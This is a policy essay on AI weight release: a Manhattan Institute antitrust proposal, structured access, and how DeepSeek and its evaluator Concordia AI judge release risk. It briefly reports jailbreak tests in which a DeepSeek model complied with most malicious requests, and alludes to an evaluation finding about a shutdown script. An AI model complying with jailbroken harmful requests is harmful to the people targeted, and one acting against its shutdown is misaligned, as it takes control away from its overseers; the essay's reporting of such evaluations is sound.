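The Manhattan Institute wants American developers to publish their models more often in exchange for an exemption from antitrust law, which can penalise rival companies for working together. The leading developers have asked Congress for such an exemption, known as a safe harbour, so that they can cooperate against security threats and distillation. Under the institute's proposal, a company that used the exemption would commit to publishing capable versions of its models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation.

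The proposal responds to a weakness in the American supply of open models. Companies publish weights when it suits them, so a start-up can't plan a product around the next release. The Manhattan Institute also reports that 81% of Chinese model releases with more than 20 billion parameters have an MIT or Apache 2.0 licence, compared with 29% of American ones. Regular American releases would let hosts compete to serve more models and would help agencies that can't use Chinese ones.

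The exemption also gives companies a reason to accept the duty. Anthropic would not have to give up its main product, and it could stay outside the arrangement. For companies that joined, the rule would answer all four questions, at least in outline. It would bind them to publish each model on schedule unless the model failed an independent evaluation.

The obvious difficulty is the length of the delay. On 3 December the best downloadable model was about three months behind the leading closed ones. If that gap persists, the position of an older closed model on the day its developer publishes the weights is roughly:

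lead over other downloadable models = current gap − delay

After a 12-month delay, the model would be nine months behind the best downloadable model. Hardly anyone would choose it for its ability, though it would add little risk and researchers might still learn from it. After a two-month delay, it would be one month ahead. That lead would attract customers but also make the model riskier to publish. Under DeepSeek's scheme it would be at L2, and the makers of important software would have had only two months to fix the flaws it could find.

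The Manhattan Institute acknowledges that a suitable release must be strong enough to beat Chinese models and safe enough to publish, without threatening developers' intellectual property. It thinks a zone that meets all three conditions exists, "even if it is narrow". The zone appears very narrow if buyers care only about ability, but wider if they also care about a model's origin or its resistance to attack. The institute cites American government tests in which DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests that used common jailbreaking techniques, compared with 8% for American reference models. Some buyers might accept a weaker model to get that extra resistance.

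Another limit on delaying release is that the developer may not control how long the delay lasts. In February 2019 OpenAI published only the smallest version of GPT-2, citing the danger of misuse, and it released larger versions in stages until November. The stages gave outsiders time to study the risks, and OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By August, however, two graduate students had trained and published their own copy of the largest version. Two students could not copy a leading model today, but rival companies with data centres can reach the same ability within months.

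A schedule would also need to specify what counts as a release. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI published the weights of Grok 2.5, an older model, under a licence that forbids using it to train other models. A company might also meet its commitment by releasing a deliberately weakened version. Congress could address both problems by requiring a permissive licence and setting a minimum score relative to the model the company sells.

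Under the antitrust exemption, companies that meet to discuss distillation might go on to discuss prices, or agree on which abilities to keep out of their published models. The Manhattan Institute presents the exemption as covering only security and theft, and a regulator could require records of the meetings. Even so, the public would be accepting more cooperation among the few companies that train the strongest models in exchange for more competition among hosts. That trade looks worthwhile only if the published models are good enough for people to use.

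### Access without publishing weights

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger et al., 2023) argues that some future models will be too dangerous to publish, at least at first, and that developers can pursue many of the aims of open source in other ways. They could give researchers and auditors special access to examine a model, support useful research with grants and better interfaces, and involve the public in decisions about how to build the model and share its profits.

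The access part of this is usually called structured access. The developer, or someone it trusts, runs the model and gives different people different permissions. An ordinary customer sees only the answers, while an approved auditor might also see the probability the model assigned to each word, inspect the model's internal values, or fine-tune a copy kept on the developer's computers.

The best case for withholding model weights since 2023 is Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic gave access only to selected security teams, so those teams could look for flaws before a downloadable model had comparable abilities. Publishing the weights would have given attackers the same chance on the same day. Ordinary users can also get access more easily without weights, now that some closed models are as cheap as downloadable ones.

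Other events in 2026 count against Seger and colleagues' claim. Hugging Face's investigators had to use a downloadable model when closed ones blocked their requests. A list of approved defenders helps only those who are already on it when an emergency comes. The suspension of Fable 5 in June would also have cut off any approved researcher in the middle of an experiment. No form of structured access could have prevented that, because structured access is designed to keep the developer in control.

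Giving a model's weights only to approved people is no safer than publishing them if one recipient leaks them. In February 2023 Meta offered the first LLaMA model to researchers who applied, and someone posted the files publicly within about a week. Structured access therefore works better when the weights stay on computers the developer controls.

Seger and colleagues are right about access for everyday use, and largely right about auditing, provided auditors get more than chat access. But their alternatives can't give a hospital or a small country the independence that having the weights does. That independence is clearly worth the risk for a small translation model, but the case for withholding the weights is much stronger for a model that could help someone design a virus.

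The main objection to structured access as a rule is that the developer chooses who gets in. It can turn away a critic or a competitor and cite security, and nobody outside can tell whether that was the real reason. One answer is to have a regulator decide, as the EU's Digital Services Act does for researchers who want internal data from the largest online platforms. They apply to a national regulator, which checks their independence, purpose and security. If it approves, the platform has to provide the data or ask for the request to be changed.

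A similar rule for AI could require developers of the most capable closed models to give approved researchers a defined level of access for a fixed period. The duty would end if a researcher misused that access. The process would be slow, as applications to a regulator usually are, and would not help a student who just wants to experiment, but it would be a large improvement on relying on the company's goodwill.

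Shared decisions are harder to arrange. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the results. The participants influenced how that model behaved, but Anthropic alone decided whether to use it and whether to publish any weights. BigCode gave its volunteers more influence because it involved them before training began. A company is unlikely to give outsiders a binding vote on a product worth billions, so this part of Seger and colleagues' proposal probably needs public money or a legal duty.

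### Who judges the danger

DeepSeek's ethics committee must approve any L2 or L3 model before the company releases its weights. The committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and from teams such as security, legal, product and operations, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. The company can invite outside experts. DeepSeek also separates the staff who test a model from those who manage its release, though both groups work for the company.

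People usually worry that such a committee will approve too much, because a release brings users and attention, but commercial pressure can also favour withholding a model. The MIT licence now lets any host undercut DeepSeek's own service. If the committee put the next model at L3 and withheld the weights, DeepSeek would be the only seller. It could then make a great deal of money from a finding that the model was dangerous, and customers couldn't tell whether the committee had acted out of caution or for profit.

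Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubts that companies will keep their safety commitments when these conflict with commercial interests. The same article gives some evidence that they sometimes do. OpenAI paused internal training to meet its safety standards, and Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January. Both decisions presumably cost money, but the companies made them voluntarily. A rule is most necessary for companies that would not make such decisions on their own.

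Outside evaluators are the usual remedy, and DeepSeek has already hired one. In its *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), Concordia AI states that it designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results. DeepSeek agreed in advance to a fee that did not depend on the findings, and it did not review or veto them. These terms remove the most direct ways a client can influence a report, and the embarrassing result about the shutdown script suggests that they worked.

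DeepSeek chose the evaluator, Concordia AI, which has some reason not to be too harsh if it wants more such work. Concordia AI also helped write the framework from which DeepSeek takes its red-line categories, so it was partly testing against its own standard. The timing is a more serious problem. DeepSeek published the weights on 13 August, and Concordia AI published its assessment 15 weeks later, on 26 November, too late to affect the release.

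A government institute has no product to sell, and Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart have both tested downloadable models. But governments have interests of their own. The US government suspended Fable 5 without publishing its reasons, and several American bills treat a model differently because it is Chinese. A Chinese developer would have grounds to suspect that an American verdict was about trade, and an American developer could suspect the same of a Chinese one.

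Anyone who decides whether to release a model has interests of their own, so it matters a good deal whether others can check the reasoning. DeepSeek promises a statement with each model describing the risks it evaluated and why it decided to publish, but it does not commit to publishing its full analysis of the safety margin for its most capable models. Some secrecy is reasonable because a detailed account of what a model can do with a virus might itself be dangerous. The company could give the full analysis to an outside evaluator in confidence and publish that evaluator's conclusion, including any disagreement.

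DeepSeek could do this under its present policy, without waiting for a law. It would have to give an evaluator the next L2 or L3 model before the committee votes, and wait for the evaluator's answer before publishing the weights.
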